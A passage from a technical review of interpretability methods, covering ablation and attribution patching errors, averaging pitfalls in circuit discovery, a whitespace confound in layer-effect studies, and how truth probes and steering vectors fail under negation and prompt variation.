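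Ordinary ablation also corresponds to a different dose on each prompt. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the dose for mean ablation and found that the median was close to 0 for both main heads. But for one of them, 40% of prompt pairs fell outside the range from −1 to +1, where the straight line no longer holds reliably.

A component can also appear redundant when no other component responds to its ablation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that patching and ablation measure different quantities even in an additive model. Patching measures the difference between a component's contributions on two prompts, while ablation measures its contribution on one.

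For example, suppose a model answers "no" if its score is negative. The score is 0.2 plus the contributions of two components, which are −0.5 each on one prompt and +2 each on another. On the "no" prompt, the score is −0.8. Patching in either component from the other prompt raises it to 1.7 and flips the answer. Removing either component raises it only to −0.3, so the answer stays the same, but removing both raises it to 0.2 and flips the answer. The answer therefore behaves like an OR gate, although the score is exactly additive. The results for GPT-2 small do not have this problem, because they are based on the margin instead of a count of changed answers.

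### Estimating effects from gradients

Testing every component separately takes too long in large models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, involves 2.7 billion neuron outputs. Attribution patching estimates all their effects at once from the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each internal value:

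estimated effect = (value on the other prompt − value on this prompt) × slope

For a component with many values, the estimate adds up these products. It takes two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, which computes all the slopes.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same over the whole change, but the slope of an OR gate changes. An OR gate, 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B), has a slope in A of 1 − B, which is 0 while B works and 1 when both components are off. For an AND gate, A × B, the slope is 1 when both work and 0 when both are off. This is why Chen and colleagues found that gradient methods miss every OR connection when they start from a working run, and every AND connection when they start from a corrupted one.

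Another error arises when a component affects the output along several paths whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose patching a component raises the output by 5.0 directly but lowers it by 4.8 through later layers, so its true total effect is 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 4%, the estimated total is 5.0 − 4.992 = 0.008, which is 25 times too small. This cancellation happens within a single pair of prompts, so averaging absolute values over many pairs does not prevent it.

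Kramár and colleagues addressed these problems with a method called AtP*. It recalculates attention weights exactly, because their slopes can be close to zero. To handle cancellation, it blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect path gives an estimate of 5.0, which is large enough for the researcher to notice the component and test it directly. The direct test would still return 0.2, because the two paths do cancel.

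Even a better gradient estimate can miss backup heads if it is computed only on the intact model. The gradient-blocking part of AtP* scored 67% at finding them on that model. When Gong and colleagues applied it before and after removing the main heads and ranked heads by the difference, the score rose to 94%, about the same as with their own method.

### Corrections published in 2026

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for curvature, which is how the slope changes along the way. They found that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, so the component's own curve predicts it poorly. A multi-step version divides the change into smaller parts and recalculates the slope and curvature for each.

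The table shows the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five attention heads with the largest true effects. The factual task is to complete a statement of fact.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22% | 47% | 18% |
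| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53% | 51% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 61% | 57% | 57% |

The five-step version works well on the name task in GPT-2 small and Llama, but its errors on factual tasks still range from 32% to 64% across the five models tested. On Pythia, the change was so large that the one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error.

These corrections still estimate the effect of one component at a time. Zhang and Wang note that patching several components together adds terms for each pair, which their method omits. The OR formula is linear in A for any fixed B, so its curvature in A is zero and the correction adds nothing. The estimated effect of removing A correctly remains zero, but it does not show that removing B as well would destroy the output.

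Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use exact tests of some components to correct the estimates for others. For one prompt, they test a small sample of neurons, find the median error and adjust all the untested estimates by that amount. This helps when most of the errors have the same sign. They use the remaining computing time to test the neurons with the largest estimated effects. In Gemma-2-9B, this method reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to test those neurons.

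To estimate a component's average effect over many prompts, the researchers instead add its mean error on a set of earlier prompts to the attribution patching estimate. This reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on factual completion in two Qwen models, compared with uncorrected attribution patching, but increased it by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. The increase was probably because the researchers had tested each head mainly on prompts where its estimated effect was large, and its errors there were not typical of its errors on other prompts.

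## Circuits and layer effects averaged over many prompts

A circuit for a whole task has to combine measurements from many prompts, and the usual way of combining them can cancel just as a PD curve can. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, describe the standard recipe:

1. On each prompt, score every connection by how much it contributes to the change in output between that prompt and an altered version of it.
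2. Average each connection's signed scores over all the prompts.
3. Keep the connections whose averages have the largest absolute values, and delete any that no longer lead anywhere.

The scores typically come from a multi-step form of attribution patching, in which the third step takes absolute values after the effects have been averaged over prompts. This keeps a negative average from counting against a connection that lowers the output on every prompt, but if a connection's effect changes sign between prompts, the positive and negative values can still cancel in the average.

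| Connection | Scores on single prompts | Mean score | Mean absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 on half, −1 on the rest | 0 | 1 |
| B | +0.2 on all | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | +1 on 5%, 0 on the rest | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A researcher who keeps two of these three connections discards A, even though no other connection has a larger effect than A on any prompt. Averaging absolute scores would rank A first, but it also lets noise raise a connection's score. A useless connection whose estimated score is randomly +0.3 or −0.3 on each prompt gets a mean absolute score of 0.3, higher than B's, while its signed mean over 1,000 prompts is typically only about 0.01.

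A common check on the finished circuit also misses effects that cancel across prompts. Researchers add up the change in output over all prompts for the circuit and divide it by the same total for the full model. A ratio of 1 counts as perfect faithfulness. Suppose the connections other than A together change the output by 3 on every prompt. With A included, the full model's change is 4 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest. A circuit without A gives 3 every time, so the two totals are equal and the ratio is 1, although the circuit is wrong by 1 on every prompt.

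The recipe and the check are consistent with each other. Wu and colleagues point out that averaging gradient-based scores is equivalent to scoring the model's summed behaviour over all the prompts, and A contributes nothing to that sum. The average misleads only someone who expects the circuit to explain individual prompts too. How much it misleads depends on whether the model uses different connections for different prompts, which researchers test by extracting a separate circuit for each prompt.

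### Circuits for single prompts

Wu and colleagues did this for 1,000 prompts that follow many sentence templates and test subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The model has to continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb and "The books on the table" with a plural one. The researchers measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections in both, divided by the number in at least one.

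The templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost zero overlap between them. Circuits also differed by template in Pythia-160M and on two other tasks.

When two groups of prompts are the same size, averaging lowers the scores of connections used in only one group but doesn't necessarily cancel them. A connection that scores 1 in one group and 0 in the other has a mean of 0.5, so a large enough circuit can include both groups' connections. If a template makes up 1% of the prompts, connections used only for that template keep 1% of their score, so they are much more likely to be left out.

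In one example, the researchers swapped the circuits for two sentences. The table shows the probability of the intended verb form minus the probability of the other form.

| | "The senators like to watch television shows and" | "The teachers the parent" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| The sentence's own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| The other sentence's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

The circuit from the first sentence made the model favour the wrong verb form on the second. Changing a circuit to control a model could therefore have the opposite effect on a sentence with a different structure. But the second sentence's circuit worked fairly well on the first, even though the two circuits overlapped by only 13%, so low overlap does not predict whether a circuit will work on another prompt. One selected pair also does not show how often such reversals happen.

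*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) studied the task from the previous section, naming the recipient of a gift. Its method needs only one run per prompt to trace which earlier components' outputs, or signals, cause each attention head to attend where it does. The prompts combined two orders of the names with 15 ways of wording the sentence.

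In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by the order of the names, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller groups that corresponded to the wording. A set of prompts may therefore be varied enough for one model but too uniform for another.

Many heads appeared in the circuits for both name orders but did not always do the same thing. One of the main name movers in GPT-2 small, head 9 in layer 9, received signals that pointed in partly opposite directions for the two orders. Averaging those signals over both orders would partly cancel them, and a list of the heads involved would not show the difference.

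Franco and colleagues also used a language model to describe the signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair. When the recipient comes first, that cue can't work, and a head relies instead on more general signs of parallel structure. These descriptions are tentative, since only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that passed a statistical test.

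### Circuits that look different but work alike

Makou and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against interpreting such differences as different mechanisms. They kept the task the same and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model had to continue with the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, or from a mixture that matched ordinary text. They extracted three circuits for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75 circuits.

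Circuits from different bands differed slightly more than circuits extracted repeatedly from the same band. To test whether this mattered, the researchers started with the connections shared by all five conditions. They then added the remaining connections from one band's circuit and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
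|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

In the largest model, two circuits from the same band overlap by less than 40%, so most of the apparent difference between bands is noise from the extraction. The added connections helped the other bands almost as much as their own. Adding the same number of random connections to that model raised accuracy by only 0.010.

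Redundancy probably explains this pattern. As with the OR gates in the previous section, the search keeps only one of two routes that can perform the same function, and small differences between prompts can determine which one it keeps. Requiring a connection to appear in all five conditions discards most such routes, and in the largest model the remaining core recovers only 14% of the circuits' accuracy. A looser core of connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovers at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. In this case, combining the circuits gives a better description than the individual circuits, which are misleading.

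Makou and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on the circuits. They copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output then matched the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. Copying between prompts in the same band gave nearly the same rate.

Whole circuits are not quite interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits from common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to size, because the circuits from rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits from common words.

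### Whether the test can detect a real difference

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one, so Makou and colleagues built a case in which the mechanisms were known to differ. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cue tokens. After the first cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy the word that followed it. After the second, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table learned in training.

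Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while removing feed-forward layers did the reverse. The researchers then ran their circuit analysis on these six models:

| | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of circuits | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy of a transferred circuit | about 1.00 | 0.58 |

The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, so the test can detect two separate mechanisms, at least when one relies on attention heads and the other on feed-forward layers. It is less clear whether the test would detect two mechanisms that share most of their components, as those for the two name orders seem to in GPT-2 small.

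The study also could not reliably detect accuracy advantages smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. It kept or removed each connection at all word positions together, so it could not show whether two bands used the same connection at different positions.

Most importantly, the researchers varied how common the words were but not how the sentence was built. They repeated the analysis on subject-verb agreement, the task that Wu and colleagues used, and again found that the circuits transferred well. But all those prompts used the same construction, in which a noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb. The two studies are therefore compatible, because the mechanism may change with sentence structure but not with word frequency. Makou and colleagues note that Franco and colleagues did not test whether their circuits transfer between name orders.

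### Extreme scores on single prompts

Looking at each prompt separately can also create problems that the average does not have. For one prompt, Wu and colleagues define unfaithfulness as

unfaithfulness = | 1 − (circuit's change in output) / (full model's change in output) |

This score reached about 20 on one agreement prompt, but most prompts from the same template had low scores. The high score came from the division used to compute it, as two invented prompts show. It did not come from averaging, because every prompt had its own circuit.

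| | Full model's change | Circuit's change | Gap | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.1 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.005 | 0.055 | 0.050 | 10 |

The gap between the circuit and the full model is the same on both prompts, but the second score is 100 times larger because the full model's output barely changes on that prompt. In the real data, the worst scores also came from prompts where the full model's output changed very little, while the gap tended to be larger on prompts where it changed a lot.

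Wu and colleagues recommend dividing the totals over all prompts, which gives little weight to prompts like the second. But in the invented example both totals are 0.505, so the result is a perfect match. Averaging the absolute gaps before dividing avoids both problems and gives 0.050 / 0.2525, or about 0.20.

### Consistent circuits that are not specific

The unit researchers choose strongly affects how consistent circuits appear. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares two units, whole components and single neurons inside the feed-forward layers, on six tasks and five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the prompt's circuit was the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit was the set of units that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. Counting appearances stops positive and negative scores from cancelling, but it drops any unit that matters only for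 a minority of prompts.

| Unit | Share of a prompt's circuit that the task circuit covers | Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The second column gives medians. The third gives the drop in a task's accuracy after removing its own circuit, minus the average drop after removing the other tasks' circuits. Component circuits were very consistent from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's circuit reduced a task's accuracy almost as much as removing its own. The component circuits consisted largely of feed-forward layers that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks' circuits were feed-forward layers.

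Neuron circuits, by contrast, were specific to their task, but the neurons that recurred across prompts were only a small part of those used on any single prompt. High consistency is therefore weak evidence that a task has one mechanism of its own, because a circuit made of general-purpose parts would also be consistent. The component circuits looked more stable than the agreement circuits of Wu and colleagues partly because that study compared single connections. GPT-2 small has about 30,000 of these, so two circuits can differ in far more ways.

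The circuits depended more on the scoring method than on the task. Component circuits that two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with an overlap of 0.56 between circuits that one of these methods found for different tasks. A difference between two published circuits may therefore be due to the method alone.

### Circuits that leave out the errors

Averages over prompts give little weight to a model's mistakes when the model rarely makes any. In Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 name prompts. When the researchers replaced everything outside the published 26-head circuit with mean outputs, the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right. On the model's errors, it did so only 15.2% of the time. Its overall agreement is

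0.99116 × 99.5% + 0.00884 × 15.2% ≈ 98.8%

A rule that always gives the correct name would agree with the model even more often, on 99.1% of prompts, but would reproduce none of the model's errors. The other circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested in this way matched 97.3% to 99.1% of the model's correct answers and 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors.

The dilution of rare errors in the average explains only part of the failure. A follow-up on the same task gave errors half of the total weight during the search for a circuit. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to only 37.0%, and agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

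A more targeted search worked better. The researchers looked for attention heads that the published circuit omits at particular word positions, and restored those that reproduced the model's errors. On 26,000 new prompts, this raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind produced at most 41.3% agreement on errors.

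Many of the recovered errors depended on a word that the task treats as irrelevant. When the researchers gave the added heads information from a prompt with "snack" in place of the original object, the extended circuit returned to the correct name on 107 of 137 errors. The object interacts with the names in these prompts, and a circuit selected for average performance had omitted this interaction.

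The gap between correct answers and errors does not appear in every comparison. Errors tend to be close decisions, which even a small inaccuracy in a circuit can reverse. Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B on one set of science questions. A circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 54.9% of the errors and 46.7% of those correct answers. On the name task, however, the gap remained after the same matching.

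### A layer effect that came from whitespace

The same problems affect studies of whole groups of layers. A researcher might disturb the early or late layers of a model, measure how much its accuracy falls on two collections of text, and conclude that the early layers specialise in one of them. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* examines such a comparison between solutions to maths problems and Wikipedia articles. The disturbance moved each layer's output 20% of the way towards its average, and the model had to predict the token three positions ahead. The measure is a difference of differences:

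effect = (early damage on maths − early damage on Wikipedia) − (late damage on maths − late damage on Wikipedia)

Damage is the fall in accuracy, so a positive effect seems to show that early layers matter especially for maths. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was +0.0253. Separating the results by the kind of token the model had to predict gave a different picture:

| Tokens to predict | Effect |
|---|---|
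| All | +0.0253 |
| Whitespace | +0.518 |
| Content words | −0.008 |
| Function words | −0.026 |
| Numbers | −0.018 |
| Punctuation | −0.098 |
| All except whitespace | −0.0247 |

Only whitespace had a positive effect, and removing it reversed the sign of the total. Whitespace made up 8.1% of the tokens to predict in the maths solutions and 2.5% in the Wikipedia articles, so the pooled comparison mixed different kinds of cases.

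We can measure how much of the result comes from this difference by giving both collections the same mix of tokens. The effect is +0.0207 with the mix from the maths solutions, +0.004 with the two collections' tokens combined, and −0.0121 with the Wikipedia mix. Letting each collection keep its own mix adds 0.0057 to the +0.0207, and a detail of how the study averages over texts subtracts 0.0011, which gives the published +0.0253. The 0.0057 is the composition effect in the strict sense, and it is less than a quarter of the total. Most of the rest is the very large whitespace effect, weighted by how common whitespace is in maths solutions.

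The whitespace effect has little to do with mathematics. Disturbing the late layers made the three models in the main analysis predict a space at 70% to 91% of positions in the maths solutions, whatever the correct prediction was, so their accuracy on whitespace rose from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. On Wikipedia text, the disturbed models tended to predict a comma or "and" instead, so accuracy on whitespace changed much less. The formula counts the improvement on the maths solutions as negative damage from disturbing the late layers, which makes the early layers look important by comparison.

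Repeating the experiment would not have exposed the problem. The pooled effect was positive in all five models tested, because each processed a similar mix of tokens. Removing whitespace doesn't always reverse the sign, but across other pairs of text collections, a check of the tokens alone predicted where it would. Among the pairs rated as medium or high risk, including the original one, removing whitespace reversed all 14 positive effects. Among the remaining pairs, it reversed 2 of 10.

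Sorting by token type can also leave another difference unnoticed. With a different disturbance and the next token as the target, content words showed a small positive effect in five models, between +0.009 and +0.015. But the undisturbed models correctly predicted more of the content words in the maths solutions, so they had more correct predictions to lose there. Once the two collections were matched on the undisturbed models' accuracy for content words, the effect ranged from −0.003 to +0.003.

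### What counts as a difference in mechanism

A difference between the circuits or layer effects for two kinds of prompt is only a starting point. Before calling it a difference in mechanism, a researcher should check four things:

1. **Repeatability.** The difference should be clearly larger than the difference between repeated extractions from the same kind of prompt, with the same scoring method and the same unit.
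2. **Transfer.** A circuit from one kind of prompt should work worse on the other kind than that kind's own circuit does. The circuits need to be of similar size, and the test should keep only the selected connections. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component raised the accuracy of an incomplete circuit by 0.22 to 0.85, which can hide a failure to transfer.
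3. **Selective damage.** Removing the parts specific to one kind of prompt should harm that kind and largely spare the other. The same should hold in reverse.
4. **Robustness.** The result should remain with an undivided measure of the gap, a different replacement value for the removed parts and a matched mix of tokens.

The two rules in the small trained transformers pass the first three checks. Word frequency fails the second, and the supposed early-layer specialisation for maths fails the fourth. Sentence structure is still undecided. The agreement circuits seem to pass the first check, because they overlap strongly within each group of templates. But the published evidence on transfer is a single pair of sentences, and the swap failed in only one direction. Testing every circuit from each group on the other group's prompts would show whether GPT-2 small has two mechanisms for agreement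 or whether the search selected different parts of the same one.

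## Probes and steering vectors built from averages

Researchers also average activations, either to read information out of a model or to change its behaviour.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. To test whether a model represents the truth of a statement, a researcher runs the model on many true and false statements, records the activation at the last token of each, and trains the probe to predict which statements are true. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's values and classifies the statement as true if the sum exceeds a threshold. The weights define a direction in activation space. One simple way to choose them is to subtract the mean activation of the false statements from that of the true ones.

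A steering vector is also often a difference between two means. Researchers average the model's activations over answers that show a behaviour, subtract the average over answers that do not, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model runs. Probes and steering vectors both summarise many cases with one direction, so anything that points in opposite directions in different cases can cancel out.

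### Truth and negation

Probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on statements that contain "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced this failure to two separate directions. In their model, the activation for a statement is

a = μ + τ·tG + τ·p·tP

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector μ is the mean activation for statements of the same topic and polarity, which the researcher subtracts first. The general truth direction tG has the same effect in affirmative and negated statements, while the effect of tP reverses under negation.

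The product τ·p is 1 for both "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. The tP term therefore records whether Paris is in France, regardless of the word "not".

The difference between the mean activations of true and false statements depends on which statements the researcher includes:

- affirmative statements only: 2(tG + tP)
- negated statements only: 2(tG − tP)
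- equal numbers of both: 2tG

In the balanced set, tP cancels in the same way as an interaction cancels in a PD curve. A probe trained only on affirmative statements keeps it. Leaving out the factor of 2, its score for a negated statement is

(tG + tP) · τ(tG − tP) = τ(|tG|² − |tP|²)

If tP is longer than tG, the score has the wrong sign for every negated statement. For example, let the two directions be at right angles, with tG = (1, 0) and tP = (0, 2):

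| Statement | Activation | Score, affirmative probe | Score, balanced probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Negated, true | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

With a threshold of zero, the balanced probe classifies all four statements correctly, but the affirmative probe misclassifies both negated ones. The affirmative probe would still reach 90% accuracy on a test set that is 90% affirmative. Readers would see that it gets every negated statement wrong only if the results for those statements were reported separately.

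Adding a few negated statements to the training data does not solve the problem. If a fraction q of the training statements is affirmative, the mean difference is proportional to tG + (2q − 1)tP. In the example, a probe built from this difference still labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true when q is above 62.5%.

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) found this reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B by writing each fact as an affirmative and a negated statement, each in a true and a false version. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. The affirmative direction scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction scored 0.954. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions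 was −0.415, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. If those two directions are equally long, tP is about 1.6 times as long as tG.

Vicidomini also summarised the same kind of data without taking a mean. Using pairs of true and false statements with both polarities mixed together, Vicidomini found the direction in which the differences within pairs were largest overall. This direction was almost the same as tP, with a cosine of 0.959, and had little in common with tG. The mean of the differences keeps the general direction, but the part that cancels in the mean can still be seen in the size and spread of the differences, much as an interaction can be seen in the spread of ICE curves.

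### How the directions change with depth and training

The relative lengths of tG and tP depend on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports the share of truth-related variance that each explained across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, tP explained about 0.38 and tG only about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, tG explained more than tP, whose share was falling.

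Each term's variance is proportional to its squared length, so an affirmative probe should reverse on negated statements in early layers and recover around the middle. This is roughly what happened. From layer 4, the probe was nearly perfect on affirmative statements about cities, but its AUC on negated ones was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers, it worked on both. A plausible explanation is that the early layers have matched the city with the country but have not yet applied the "not". Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions reflects a stage in the model's computation rather than a universal property of how models represent truth.

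The choice of layer may also have affected a comparison of models by Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which in the algebra requires only that tG be longer than tP.

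Bao and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the models, because different types of probe gave similar results in the more capable models. However, they tested each model at only one layer, which for Llama-3.1-8B was layer 12. Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong at that layer in the instruction-tuned version. Even when an affirmative probe fails, a model may still have a general truth direction that a balanced probe could find.

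Training can also reverse the result. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained probes on simple affirmative statements about geography and tested them on negated ones. The study measured d′, the distance between the scores of true and false statements in units of their typical spread. d′ is negative when false statements score higher than true ones.

| Model | Affirmative probe on negated statements, before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Model's own answers, before | After |
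|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | −1.28 | +0.69 | 0.80 | 3.36 |
| Apertus | −1.43 | +3.05 | −0.88 | 4.54 |

A probe trained on the negated statements separated true from false perfectly in both models, before and after fine-tuning, so the information was available even when Apertus answered in reverse. The models' answers may have followed the affirmative direction, but Laubrock did not test this for individual statements.

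### Changing the direction inside a model

A probe can find information that the model does not use, so researchers also need to change the activations and observe the output. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, November 2026) describes a causal test for negation. Each prompt gave one or three statements, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The model had to answer whether the claim was true, false or impossible to determine.

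The correct answer depends on a product of three quantities:

r = m × p₁ × p₂

Here m is 1 if the statement and the claim describe the same event and 0 otherwise, and p₁ and p₂ are their polarities. The answer is "true" if r is 1, "false" if it is −1 and "cannot be determined" if it is 0. Negating the statement reverses the answer when the events match and has no effect when they don't. Even when the events match, negating the statement has a mean effect of zero on r if half of the claims are negated.

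Doan and colleagues searched for the parts of the activation that represent the match m and the relative polarity p₁ × p₂. They then replaced those parts with values from other prompts. In the most demanding test, they started with prompts where the events did not match, and tried to produce a "true" or "false" answer by changing one part or both:

| Model | Intended answer | Success, better single change | Success, both changes |
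|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini | False | 0.5% | 62.8% |
| Phi-4 Mini | True | 12.5% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | False | 0.7% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | True | 2.8% | 98.5% |

The two parts work much like the AND arrangement in the section on ablation, so a researcher who changed one at a time would have concluded that neither has much influence on these prompts.

Another test shows how an average can hide a failed control. The researchers copied only the relative polarity into prompts with matching events. The answer should stay the same if the copied value is the same, and reverse if it is the opposite. In Qwen3-8B, values from other matching prompts had the expected effect at least 98% of the time. Opposite values from non-matching prompts also reversed the answer 99.9% of the time, but when the value was the same, the answer stayed the same only 11.0% of the time. Copying from non-matching prompts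 therefore reversed most answers, whether the copied value was the same or the opposite.

The mean of 99.9% and 11.0% is about 55%, which would look like a moderately successful transfer. To avoid being misled by such an average, Doan and colleagues use the lowest score among the relevant controls when they identify what a part of the activation represents. They caution that the failure may come from the part they found, since its training did not include this comparison.

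### Labels that no single direction can separate

Some information in an activation has no linear direction at all. Suppose a layer stores two features of the input separately, x₁ along one direction and x₂ along another. Each is −1 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. The label is the exclusive-or of the two, meaning that it is "yes" if they differ and "no" if they are equal. A linear probe with weights a and b gives these scores:

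| x₁ | x₂ | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Yes | a − b |
| −1 | 1 | Yes | b − a |
| 1 | 1 | No | a + b |
| −1 | −1 | No | −a − b |

The mean score is zero for both labels, so the difference between the mean activations is zero too. The two scores for each label are equal in size and opposite in sign, so neither label tends to have higher scores, and the AUC is exactly 0.5 for any choice of weights.

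The probe's accuracy can still look fairly high. With a = b = 1 and a rule that answers "no" only when the score is above 1, the probe is right on three of the four combinations, for an overall accuracy of 75%, but it is always wrong when both features are −1.

The truth of the statements about cities has this structure, since it depends on whether the city is in the named country and whether the sentence contains "not". A layer that stored only these two features would contain everything needed to judge a statement, but no linear probe could rank true statements above false ones on a balanced set. A general truth direction exists only after the model has combined the two features.

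A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can sometimes recover what a linear one misses. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes predicted the state of the board poorly, while nonlinear probes had an error of 1.7% in the best layer, compared with about 26% on a network with random weights. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), when GPT-OSS-20B used a high level of reasoning, nonlinear probes predicted whether it would succeed on a task with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for linear probes. Under standard decoding, nonlinear probes gave little or no improvement over linear ones.

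But a nonlinear probe may compute the combination itself. If it predicts an exclusive-or, the model may have stored only the two separate features.

A different problem arises if the model does store the exclusive-or and one feature is fixed in the training data. If x₂ is always −1, the exclusive-or is true exactly when x₁ = 1, so a probe trained to detect x₁ can learn either one. A probe that learned the exclusive-or will give the wrong answer once x₂ becomes 1. *Compressed Computation* (2025) offers a reason this need not happen often. In a small trained network, reading out the exclusive-or required larger weights than reading out the plain feature, and most training methods for probes penalise large weights.

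In the early layers of a language model, the same penalty could favour the wrong direction, because a longer direction needs smaller weights to produce the same score. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the longer direction is tP.

### Steering some prompts the wrong way

In the usual method, each training question comes with one answer that shows the target behaviour and one that doesn't. If dᵢ is the difference between the activations for the two answers to question i, the steering vector is the mean of these differences:

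v = (1/n) × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that no other fixed vector has a smaller mean squared distance from the individual differences. The reason is that, for any candidate v,

mean of |dᵢ − v|² = |mean of dᵢ − v|² + mean of |dᵢ − mean of dᵢ|²

Choosing the mean difference makes the first term on the right zero. The second term is the variation between questions, which no fixed vector can reduce. In tests on seven behaviours, the mean difference also gave higher accuracy than three other ways of choosing the vector. For refusal, its accuracy was 90%, and the others ranged from 64% to 80%. But Im and Li note that the vector with the smallest average error may not be the best for every prompt.

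Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, first reported how often steering has the opposite of its intended effect. They tested 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's opinions, personality or attitude to risk. For each question, they measured the model's score for the target answer minus its score for the other answer, and how this margin changed with steering strength. In several datasets, steering moved the margin in the wrong direction for almost half of the questions. In some datasets, the effects formed two separate clusters, one of them negative.

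Part of the variation came from how the question presented the answers. The target answer was A as often as B in the training data, so the steering vector should not simply favour one letter. Steering nevertheless worked better for B in a dataset about accepting changes to the model's goals, and better for A in one about self-awareness. Balancing the data can remove the letter's main effect from the vector, but the model can still respond to that vector differently depending on whether the target answer is A or B. In many datasets, the letters and the words "yes" and "no" explained only a small part of the variation, so the relevant subgroups remain unknown.

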